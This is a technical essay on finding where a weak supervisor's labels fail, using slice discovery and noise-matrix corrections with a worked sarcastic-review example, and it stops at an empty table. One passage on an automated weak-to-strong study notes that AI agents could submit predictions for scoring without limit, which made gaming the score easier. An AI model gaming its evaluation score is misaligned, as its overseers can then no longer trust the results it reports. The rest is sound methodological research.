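# Slice discovery for finding where a weak supervisor's labels fail

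## Weak labels, gold labels and the question of where a supervisor fails

Slice discovery is a set of machine-learning methods for finding groups of inputs on which a model makes unusually many mistakes. Researchers developed it to audit finished classifiers, but it can also audit a source of training labels. A weak supervisor is a cheap, fallible source of labels, such as a small model, a set of hand-written rules or a crowd of paid annotators. It labels a large set of examples, the pool, and a stronger model, the student, trains on these weak labels. Teams do this when correct labels for the whole pool would cost too much. They can usually afford a gold set, perhaps a few hundred examples with labels they trust to be correct. A gold set is rarely large enough to train the student, but teams can compare its labels with the weak ones and count the disagreements. These can be very unevenly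 spread across kinds of input. A supervisor may be nearly flawless on most of the pool and wrong more than half the time on one kind of input.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The student in this arrangement can end up more accurate than the labels it trained on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the effect its name. They worked at OpenAI on the problem of how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they let a small model stand in for the people. First they finetuned the small model on correct labels and had it label examples it had not trained on. Then they finetuned a large model on those weak labels. Finally they finetuned the same large model on correct labels, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. The three accuracies give a measure they called performance gap recovered (PGR):

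$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

With a supervisor at 82%, a ceiling of 92% and a student at 87%, PGR is 0.5.

Almost every student beat its supervisor, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language-classification datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered over half. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

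The usual explanation is that a large pretrained model already represents most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, raises the concern that the student may also learn to imitate the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that this happens to some extent. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were correct, which cannot happen on a two-way choice unless the student repeats some of the mistakes.

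The number of a supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats depends on the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues gave one supervisor only some of the features that the student could see, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student then barely improved on its supervisor. When they replaced those weak labels with correct labels flipped at random, at the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also flipped the labels of the longest inputs, again at a matched error rate, and students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model. In the most extreme version, they pasted the weak label into the prompt, and average PGR under ordinary finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. These errors are artificial, but the experiments show that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine what the student learns,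 because a student can learn errors that follow a pattern, while random errors tend to cancel out.

Theory supports this, though under stricter assumptions than practice meets. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved that the student's loss falls below the supervisor's by at least the amount of disagreement left between the two after training. The proof requires a convex class of student models that can express the correct answer, and a training loss that runs in the reverse of the usual direction. Under those conditions, a student that has reproduced every weak label has no guaranteed gain. For students that learn linearly from their labels, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in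 one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when it cannot represent the direction in which the supervisors err most, because it then filters that error out. A strong language model very probably can represent sarcasm, so it could inherit a supervisor's errors on sarcastic text.

Reported values of performance gap recovered (PGR) have risen a lot since 2023, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to game the score, but their best method also carried over to mathematics and coding data. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the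 supervisor's error rate varies with features of the individual input. When Wen and colleagues tested this method on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They attribute this to a weak signal from the larger model and suspect that better prompting would have strengthened it.

### Slices, embeddings and noise matrices

A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, such as hotel reviews or reviews under ten words long. An error slice is a slice in which the supervisor's error rate is well above its average. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper on slice discovery, opens with the standard example, which comes from medicine. Classifiers meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. As a result, they often made errors on patients without a drain,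 for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

Researchers choose how much worse a slice has to be. Eyuboglu and colleagues require accuracy inside the slice to be lower than accuracy outside it by a set margin, which was 10 percentage points for the models they trained. They also want slices to be coherent, meaning that a domain expert would recognize the members as similar. A list of every example the supervisor got wrong has a 100% error rate, but it is useless for predicting the next mistake because it isn't coherent.

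A slicing function is a rule that decides whether an example belongs to a slice, such as "contains the word *hotel*". In *Domino* these functions take the correct label as one of their inputs, which is reasonable for auditing a classifier on labeled data. Nobody has the correct labels for the pool, so a slicing function for weak supervision can use only the input and the supervisor's output, even if someone used gold labels to find the function.

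An error slice can arise when a small model sees few examples of some group in training. The model tends to make mistakes on that group and then passes them on to the student it supervises. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors finetuned on data in which one group is a small minority. When the student fails to improve on such a supervisor, they propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This method needs no group labels.

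Most slices carry no such record, and researchers usually look for them using embeddings. An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent an input, which lets us measure distances between inputs. Two complaints about late delivery can have nearby vectors even if they share hardly any words. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, make a strong version of this assumption, that each example has the same true class as its two nearest neighbors. This is plausible for well-processed photographs but less safe for a sarcastic compliment, whose nearest neighbor may be a sincere one.

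The remaining terms describe the errors themselves. A noise matrix $T$ is a table of the probabilities that an example of true class $i$ receives weak label $j$. Zhu and colleagues write the general version as

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\text{weak label} = j \mid \text{true class} = i,\ \text{input} = x).$$

If a supervisor calls 20% of negative reviews positive, the entry in the "negative" row and "positive" column is 0.2. When the matrix is the same for every input, the $x$ drops out and the noise is class-dependent. For example, a labeler might misread 20% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, regardless of subject or style. Under input-dependent noise, the probability of an error also varies with the input itself, as when a labeler does worse on long reviews than on short ones of the same class. Zhu and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes class-dependent noise, which is simpler.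 Burns and colleagues describe the errors of real weak models as "instance-dependent", which is another term for input-dependent.

### A labeler that misses sarcasm

Suppose a shop uses a small sentiment model to mark each of its 10,000 customer reviews positive or negative. The model labels each review by the literal meaning of its words. One review in five is sarcastic, and the model mislabels 70% of those and 5% of the rest.

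| | Reviews | Wrong weak labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| Other | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,800 | 18% |

The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, both among the sarcastic reviews and among the rest, and positive reviews are mislabeled as negative as often as the reverse.

Sarcasm can invert sentiment in either direction. Yaghoobian (2021), in *Sarcasm Detection*, pairs "He has the best taste in music!", said with contempt, with "She always makes dry jokes!", said with admiration. In real reviews, one direction is probably more common than the other. *Sarcasm Detection Framework Using Context, Emotion and Sentiment Features* (2022) treats sarcasm simply as negative sentiment under a positive surface, which a sentiment model may then classify as positive. The example uses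 an even split so that a review's class gives no information about whether its label is wrong, and errors can be predicted only from the input.

The 70% is also an assumption, and a severe one compared with the 1% to 30% error rates that Eyuboglu and colleagues used when they built slices with faulty labels for their benchmark. Published work on sarcasm supports the direction of the effect more firmly than any particular size. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, cites earlier studies showing that sentiment models struggle with sarcasm, and reports that one such model's mean confidence was 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others. The tweets had no correct sentiment labels, so the model's accuracy on them is unknown. But its confidence varied far more within each group than between them (the standard deviations were about 0.17), so a shop whose labeler behaved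 like this could not remove its sarcasm problem by discarding low-confidence labels.

Agreement between neighbors is another possible substitute for gold labels, since close neighbors with the same true class should receive the same weak label unless the supervisor makes an error. Zhu and colleagues turn the rates of agreement into equations for the noise matrix. But in the sarcastic slice, where the two classes are equally common, error rates of 70% and 30% produce exactly the same pattern of agreement. Choosing between them requires assuming that the supervisor is right more often than wrong, which is false in this slice. Li and Cai make the general point for their linear students. If the truth changes and the supervisor's errors change to compensate, its outputs stay the same, so no amount of unlabeled data can reveal the change, but a few correct labels can.

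In a random sample of 200 reviews that someone has labeled carefully, on average 40 will be sarcastic, 28 of them with wrong weak labels, and the other 160 will include 8 wrong weak labels. Someone who knew to separate the sarcastic reviews would see the problem at once, but anyone else would see only an overall error rate of 18% (36 of 200).

The noise matrices put the same contrast in a form that a training method can use. With rows for the true class and columns for the weak label, positive first, they are

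$$T_{\text{all}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.18\\0.18&0.82\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{sarcastic}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.30&0.70\\0.70&0.30\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{other}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

The global noise matrix $T_{\text{all}}$ is correct on average but fits neither ordinary nor sarcastic reviews. It implies an 82% chance that the customer was pleased when the weak label is positive, but the true figure is 95% for ordinary reviews and 30% for sarcastic ones. Can correcting or reweighting each slice recover accuracy that one global matrix cannot?

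In this example the slices are known and the error rates are exact. In practice, someone has to find the slices and then estimate each slice's matrix from the gold labels that fall inside it. With 200 gold labels, the standard error on the overall error rate is a little under 3 percentage points. On the sarcastic slice, with 40 labels, it is about 7 points.

Researchers disagree about how to use so few correct labels. One approach estimates a single noise matrix from the whole gold set and trains the student so that its predictions, once passed through the matrix, match the weak labels (forward correction). Another clusters the inputs by their embeddings and estimates a noise matrix for each cluster. A third doesn't group the inputs and instead estimates a trust score for each weak label, which is the probability that the label is correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi,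 2026) takes this approach and trains students only on the labels with the highest scores.

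## The case for one noise matrix estimated from the gold set

The main argument for a single noise matrix is that it requires few estimates. With two classes, there are only two error rates to estimate, one for truly positive inputs and one for truly negative ones, because each row of the matrix sums to one. The shop's 200 gold reviews include about 100 of each class, so an estimated error rate of 18% has a standard error of just under 4 percentage points. If the shop split its reviews into five equal clusters and estimated both rates in each, every estimate would use about 20 reviews and have a standard error of almost 9 points.

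Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021) state this as a guarantee in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*. If a classifier has learned the probabilities of the weak labels exactly, and there are $n$ gold examples of each class, the chance that a given entry of the estimated matrix is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For an error of more than 15 percentage points, this bound is about 2% with 100 gold examples per class, but 81% with 20 per class, which is too loose to be useful. When the classifier is imperfect, the bound has further terms, but these shrink as the pool of weakly labeled examples grows, and that pool is easy to enlarge.

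The advantage of a single matrix grows with the number of classes. A matrix has 90 free entries for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred, and using a separate matrix for each cluster multiplies those figures by the number of clusters.

### Forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, gave forward correction its name. The noise matrix converts the student's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the weak label. If the student gives class $i$ probability $p_i(x)$ and the weak label is $j$, the loss is

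$$-\log \sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i(x).$$

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.9 to a review being positive. Under $T_{\text{all}}$, the probability of a positive weak label is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.76, which leaves 0.24 for a negative one. If the weak label is negative, the loss is −log 0.24, about 1.4. Without the correction, it would be −log 0.1, about 2.3. The correction therefore reduces the student's loss when it contradicts a label that may well be wrong.

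Patrini and colleagues proved that if the matrix is correct and invertible, and the student is flexible enough, the student that minimizes this loss on weak labels is the same one that would minimize the ordinary loss on correct labels. The reason is simple in the two-class case. Let $q$ be the share of positive weak labels among inputs like this one, and let both classes have the same error rate $\eta$. The loss is lowest when the converted prediction equals $q$, and solving for the student's own probability of "positive" gives

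$$p = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

With $\eta$ = 0.18, the student learns $p$ = 1 for a kind of review that gets positive labels 82% of the time. It treats all of these reviews as positive and the other 18% of labels as mistakes.

The method also tolerates small errors in the matrix. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) describes the matrix as a threshold, where training favors another class over the observed weak label only if the student's odds for that class over the label are already high enough. Under $T_{\text{all}}$ those odds have to exceed 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. If the relevant entries are each off by at most 15% of their value, roughly one standard error on the shop's overall error rate, the threshold changes by a factor of at most 1.35.

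### Gold loss correction

Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix without any gold labels, by looking for inputs that almost certainly belong to a particular class and reading off the weak-label probabilities there. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used a gold set instead and called their method gold loss correction. It starts from the fact that a matrix entry is an average over all the inputs of a class:

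$$T_{ij} = \int P(\text{weak} = j \mid \text{true} = i,\, x)\; p(x \mid \text{true} = i)\,dx.$$

Nobody can observe the first factor directly. But if the weak label and the true label are independent given the input, the true class drops out of it, leaving $P(\text{weak} = j \mid x)$. Any classifier that has learned to predict the weak labels estimates that quantity. The procedure is then:

1. Train a classifier $f$ on the pool, with the weak labels as targets.
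2. Take the gold examples of class $i$, a set $A_i$, and average the classifier's output probabilities over them to fill row $i$ of the matrix:

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x \in A_i} f_j(x).$$

3. Train a new model, the student, on everything. Pool examples go through forward correction with $\hat T$, and gold examples use the ordinary loss, since their labels need no correcting.

Averaging the classifier's probabilities matters because a count of its top answers can miss the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor flipped 18% of labels at random. The classifier would give the correct class a probability of 82% on every input, so its top answer would always be right, and a table of its top answers would show no errors. Hendrycks and colleagues tried such a table as a baseline and found it highly biased. A team that can run its supervisor on the gold reviews can also count the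 wrong labels directly, as in the earlier example with 36 errors in 200.

The independence assumption is mild. It holds for any supervisor that gets only the student's input, because such a supervisor has no other information about the true class. It could fail if annotators saw each customer's star rating while the student got only the text. Hendrycks and colleagues also prove that it holds whenever the input fully determines the true class.

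This differs from the assumption of class-dependent noise, which is that the weak label is independent of the *input* given the *true class*. Forward correction requires class-dependent noise, but estimating the matrix does not. The shop's sentiment model reads only the text, so the estimate is sound and gives $T_{\text{all}}$. The problem arises when forward correction applies that one matrix to every review.

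Gold loss correction works well when noise is class-dependent. Hendrycks and colleagues flipped the labels of IMDb film reviews at eleven rates from 0% to 100% and averaged the student's error across the rates. With 5% of the training reviews as gold examples, the average error was 25.2% with correction, 49.2% without it, and 36.9% for a model trained on the gold examples alone. Most of the gain comes from the high flip rates. Once more than half of the labels are wrong, an uncorrected student learns to predict the opposite labels, while a matrix estimated from gold labels shows that they are reversed. The method also had lower error than meta-learned reweighting of individual examples. In a test on images, the true matrix improved on the estimated one by less than a percentage point.

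### A test on labels from a weak classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran an early version of the weak-to-strong setup. They trained an image classifier for only ten passes over the data, used it to label the pool and trained a student on those labels. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. One of their baselines was distillation, in which a network trained only on the gold set also labels the pool, and the student learns from a blend of its labels and the weak ones.

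| Dataset | Gold share | Gold only | No correction | Distillation | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 62.9 | 28.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.6 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 31.3 | 25.9 | 17.8 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 82.4 | 71.1 | 88.3 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 67.3 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 52.2 | 56.9 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

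*Student's test error, in percent.*

Gold loss correction beat the uncorrected student in every row. It lost to distillation only at the largest gold share on each dataset, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. This fits the argument that a noise matrix needs little gold data because it has few entries to estimate, whereas distillation has to train a whole network on the gold set. With 500 gold images, distillation was hardly better than training on those images alone.

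But the correction gained only 1.4 points with 500 images, the case closest to the gold sets most teams can afford. The larger gains came with thousands of gold labels, and some of that improvement came from training the student directly on the gold examples. A variant that treated the gold examples in the same way but estimated its matrix without them had errors of 30.9%, 25.5% and 22.9% on CIFAR-10, so the better matrix reduced error by about 4 points at each gold share.

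The labels in this test were also easier to learn from than a real supervisor's. Hendrycks and colleagues sampled each label from the weak classifier's output probabilities instead of using its top answer. They sampled at a temperature of 5, which means dividing the raw scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities. If the best class leads the runner-up by 5 in raw score, the odds between them are normally 148 to 1, but at this temperature they are only 2.7 to 1. The sampled labels were correct just 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100, but many of the errors were effectively random, and random errors tend to cancel out in training. That is probably why the uncorrected student's error was only 28.3% when 60% of its training labels were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also took this result as a sign that the labels had little bias.

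A supervisor that gives its top answer repeats the same mistake on the same kind of input. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared students trained on labels from a model that had learned from medical images and their captions with students trained on correct labels flipped at random at the same rate. On tissue slides, the model's errors lowered students' AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random flips did. On images of skin lesions, they lowered it by 0.08 to 0.20 more. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, students did slightly better with the model's errors, by 0.03 to 0.04. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's rough separation of normal from abnormal images, which carries some information about many diseases at once. Structured errors are therefore not always worse than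 random ones, but a test with mostly random errors is weak evidence of how a correction handles structured ones.

### The sarcastic reviews under a global matrix

In the global matrix for the shop's pool, the estimated flip rate is 0.18 for both classes. Each review's weak label is therefore also its more likely true class, so relabeling every review with its more likely class would not change any labels.

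Forward correction does change something. Consider sarcastic reviews whose true class is positive, and assume a student that can recognize them and has plenty of data. These reviews get a positive weak label with probability 0.30. Without correction, the student learns to call them positive with probability 0.30, so it is 70% confident in the wrong answer. With the global matrix it learns

$$p = \frac{0.30 - 0.18}{1 - 2\times 0.18} = \frac{0.12}{0.64} \approx 0.19,$$

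and its confidence in the wrong answer rises to 81%. The slice's own matrix would have given (0.30 − 0.70)/(1 − 1.40) = 1, the correct answer with full confidence.

This happens because, when both classes have the same error rate below one half, the correction formula stretches every prediction away from 0.5, here by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. This helps with ordinary positive reviews, which get positive labels 95% of the time, by raising the student's probability to 1. For sarcastic reviews, the prediction starts on the wrong side of 0.5, and the stretch moves it further in that direction. Training favors the opposite of a weak label only when the student's odds for the opposite class exceed 4.6 to 1. In the sarcastic slice, the right threshold would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43 to 1, because a weak label there is evidence for the opposite class.

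The correction moves no prediction across 0.5, so it doesn't change the student's accuracy. The student gets every ordinary review right and every sarcastic one wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. The supervisor's accuracy is higher, at 82%, because it labels 30% of the sarcastic reviews correctly, while the student has learned to give them all the supervisor's most common label.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that training on the uncorrected gold examples lets the method handle some input-dependent noise, but there are too few of them in this example. About 20 gold reviews are both sarcastic and positive, against 1,000 such reviews in the pool, and minimizing the combined loss raises the student's probability from 0.19 to only about 0.23. Each gold review would have to count about 13 times before the student changed its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues found that repeating gold examples helped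 on another dataset, but with so few examples the student may memorize them.

The even split between positive and negative sarcasm also makes the errors in this example unusually hard to correct with a global matrix. Suppose instead that all 2,000 sarcastic reviews were negative, complaints phrased as praise. The error rate would then be 31% on negative reviews and 5% on positive ones, so the matrix would reflect part of the problem. The supervisor would still label a sarcastic complaint positive 70% of the time, but the corrected student would call it positive with probability (0.70 − 0.31)/(0.95 − 0.31) ≈ 0.61, which is still wrong but less confident. If the supervisor mislabeled 60% of sarcastic reviews instead of 70%, the same calculation would give 0.49, and the student would get them right. A single matrix can therefore fix some errors in a slice if the slice falls mostly in one class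 and the supervisor's errors there are not too frequent.

### How well one matrix does when noise varies with the input

Researchers who use a single matrix know that real noise rarely depends only on the class. Patrini and colleagues called the assumption an approximation and thought it most suitable where classes are so alike that non-experts confuse them regardless of the example, as with dog breeds. The usual defense is that the approximation works anyway. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption and cites two earlier papers for its effectiveness in practice, even where noise may vary between inputs.

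De Juan and colleagues' own estimator needs no gold labels. For each class, it learns to accept the inputs that most reliably get that weak label, subject to a minimum number of acceptances. Nearly all the accepted inputs should belong to the class, so the frequencies of their weak labels fill in the class's part of the matrix. Earlier methods relied on the estimated probabilities at a single input, where one bad estimate can spoil the result. Because the new estimator averages over many inputs, they could prove error bounds for finite samples, which they believe are the first for this problem. In experiments on images of digits and data on printed letters, the error of their matrix kept falling as the sample grew, while the older method's error leveled off. The experiments measured only the matrix's error, so they do not test whether a student benefits when the noise varies with the input.

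On the shop's reviews, this estimator would probably give a different matrix from the gold labels. Ordinary positive reviews get positive labels most reliably, at 95%, so it would use those and estimate an error rate of 5%, which is right for four reviews in five. The student's probability that a sarcastic positive review is positive would be (0.30 − 0.05)/0.90 ≈ 0.28 instead of 0.19, which is closer to the truth but still below 0.5, so the student would still classify the review as negative.

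*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021), one of the two papers that de Juan and colleagues cite, claims "certain robustness" to input-dependent noise based on results from Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with labels taken from online marketplaces. Kye and colleagues provide stronger evidence from the same dataset. Their method re-estimates a single matrix from a batch of gold examples at every training step, and it reached 77.8% accuracy, or 77.1% without an added step that relabels the pool. They list gold loss correction at 73.7%. But Hendrycks and colleagues reported 80.7% for gold loss correction in their own run, with a different network and training schedule, so gaps of a few points between published figures may have little to do with the matrix. These methods also had about 50,000 gold images, far more than the few hundred that make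 a global matrix attractive.

The assumption visibly hurts performance in experiments where researchers control the noise. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a substantial gap between how matrix-based methods perform under uniformly random noise and under input-dependent noise.

The most relevant evidence for weak supervision comes from labels that actual models produced. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, labeled text and image datasets with a 7-billion-parameter language model, small classifiers and sets of rules that a language model generated in the style of hand-written ones. They then estimated one matrix per dataset, trained a model with a form of forward correction and used its predictions to revise the labels. They repeated this cycle several times, which removed about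 a quarter of the label errors on average. On one news dataset, the error rate fell from 44.1% to 16.4% for the rule-based labels, but only from 19.0% to 16.3% for the language model's labels.

Nguyen and colleagues used no gold set, and their repeated relabeling makes it hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the matrix. When they skipped the matrix-based training and relabeled the news articles with an earlier model's predictions, the error rate of the language model's labels rose slightly, to 20.1%. But that version also left out the gradual revision of the labels. One error that remained after the full method was an aerial photograph of a railway station labeled "stadium". The building had a large red roof, like many stadiums, and little in the picture suggested a railway.

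## How slice discovery finds groups of inputs the supervisor gets wrong

The shop could give sarcastic reviews their own noise matrix if it knew which reviews were sarcastic. Slice discovery methods search for groups like this that nobody has named in advance.

### The formal problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues gave the task its formal statement. A slice discovery method receives a trained classifier $h$ and a set of labeled examples $(x, y)$. It returns slicing functions $\psi$, each of which outputs 1 for members of a slice and 0 for everything else. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require the error inside a slice to exceed the overall average by a margin $\epsilon$:

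$$E[\ell(h(x),y)\mid \psi(x,y)=1] \;>\; E[\ell(h(x),y)] + \epsilon.$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both sides of the inequality are error rates. The supervisor gets 70% of the sarcastic reviews wrong, against an average of 18%, so they qualify for any margin below 52 points. The inequality doesn't require the group to be coherent, and the methods differ mainly in how they try to find coherent groups.

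To audit a weak supervisor, we substitute the supervisor for $h$ and the gold set for the labeled examples. The definition works for a neural network, a set of rules or a crowd, although some methods need access to a network's internals. Yu and colleagues require examples that the model did not train on, because a network often makes almost no mistakes on its training data. For the same reason, the gold set should contain nothing the supervisor trained on.

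This literature already discusses slices with bad labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention labeling heuristics that work only on images from one type of scanner, and annotators from one country who label another country's street signs. The shop's case differs most in the amount of data. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) used 20,000 labeled reviews to audit a sentiment model, a hundred times as many as the shop has.

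### Domino

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first embeds every labeled example with a pretrained model. For photographs they used CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. The choice of embedding model matters a lot. Domino uses principal component analysis to reduce vectors with more than 256 dimensions to 128, mainly to speed up the next step.

That step fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example belongs to one of 25 hidden groups. Group $j$ has a share $\pi_j$ of the data, a Gaussian distribution over embeddings with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$, a set of frequencies $p_j$ for the true labels and another set $q_j$ for the model's predictions. For embeddings $z_i$, true labels $y_i$ and weak labels $\hat y_i$, the fit maximizes

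$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{25} \pi_j\; N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; q_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}.$$

The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating which group each example belongs to and re-estimating the groups from those memberships. Each group starts from one cell of the confusion matrix, such as positive reviews with negative weak labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues had tried starting from ordinary clusters, but the resulting groups mixed errors with correct answers. After fitting, Domino keeps the groups with the largest gap between $p_j$ and $q_j$.

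The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the labels count relative to the embedding. Suppose two groups of positive reviews are equally large, and the supervisor calls 90% of group A negative and 90% of group B positive. If a positive review has a negative weak label, that label favors group A by 9 to 1 when $\gamma = 1$. But if the review's embedding fits group B slightly better, by 0.1 in log density per dimension, then over 128 dimensions the embedding favors group B by $e^{12.8}$, or about 360,000 to 1. The review therefore joins group B, where most labels are correct, and the error is hard to find. At $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the weak label's odds become $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion to 1, and the review joins group A. They advise lowering $\gamma$ when slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

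The mixture treats the true label and the weak label as independent within each group. If all the sarcastic reviews formed one group, half of its true labels and half of its weak labels would be positive. The gap between $p_j$ and $q_j$ would then be zero, so Domino would rank the group last even though 70% of its weak labels are wrong. Domino can find the problem only by splitting the group into positive reviews marked negative and negative reviews marked positive. The starting point and the high $\gamma$ both encourage this split. With 200 gold labels, though, each half would contain only about 14 reviews, too few to reliably estimate a mean and a variance in 128 dimensions. A team with so few labels would need far fewer dimensions and groups.

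Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the result. The candidate phrases are templates such as "a photo of" filled in with common words. Newer methods can have a model write the description instead. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts each class's average embedding before clustering, so that the clusters reflect an object's surroundings more than the object itself, and then has a generative vision-language model describe each cluster.

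Eyuboglu and colleagues also built the first large benchmark for these methods. Each of its 1,235 settings has a dataset, a trained model and at least one slice known in advance. The data are photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, with no text. Some slices are rare in training, some break a correlation that the model relies on, and some have faulty training labels. The main score is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most confident members that belong to the known slice. Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but on the slices that broke a correlation it sometimes did worse than a baseline that only sorted examples by confusion matrix cell.

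### Other ways to define a slice

Spotlight, which preceded and inspired Domino, searches the embedding space for one region with high loss instead of dividing the whole space into groups as Domino does. An example with embedding $x_i$ gets the weight $\max(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0)$, which is largest at the region's center $\mu$ and falls to zero at its edge. The algorithm adjusts the center and the width (through $\tau$) to maximize the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight that keeps the region from shrinking onto a single example with high loss. To find another slice, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

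In their audit of the sentiment model, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum region size at 5% of the data. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. Another contained long-winded reviews of novels. Sorting the reviews by loss would have missed both groups, because in almost all of the highest-loss reviews the star rating contradicted the text. Spotlight uses only the size of the loss, not the direction of the error, so it could keep the sarcastic reviews in one slice if they lie close together in the embedding space.

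InfEmbed groups errors by their cause. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples pushed the model toward them. An influence function estimates how much the loss on one example would change if someone retrained the model without a given training example. Wang and colleagues compress these estimates into a short vector for each example, computed from the gradient of its loss, and cluster the vectors with k-means. If we consider only the model's last layer, the similarity between two examples is

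$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;\cdot\;x^{\top}x',$$

where $y$ is the true label written as a vector, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the last-layer representation. Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9 on two similar sarcastic reviews. The first factor is 1.62 if both errors run in the same direction and −1.62 if they run in opposite directions. InfEmbed therefore also separates the two kinds of sarcastic error, and it needs no $\gamma$ to do so. Another version keeps splitting clusters until it finds slices above a chosen size and below a chosen accuracy, which is easier to specify than a number of clusters. The method does require the supervisor's gradients and training data, so it cannot audit a crowd, a set of rules or a model behind an API.

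Yu and colleagues instead make coherence something an algorithm can maximize directly. They link each example to its nearest neighbors in the embedding space and define a slice's manifold compactness as the average number of links per member to other members. A slice can then stretch along a curve, as long as its members form a chain of neighbors. On celebrity photographs, compactness rose each time they narrowed a slice by adding an attribute. Variance, the obvious alternative, should have fallen, but it rose from 36.2 to 39.6 when they went from blond people to blond men. Their algorithm gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

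$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\le\alpha n,$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbors of $i$, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ examples that the slice may contain. The first term favors high loss and the second favors compactness. Yu and colleagues tested it on the 886 publicly available settings of Domino's benchmark:

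| Method | Broken correlation | Rare | Faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|
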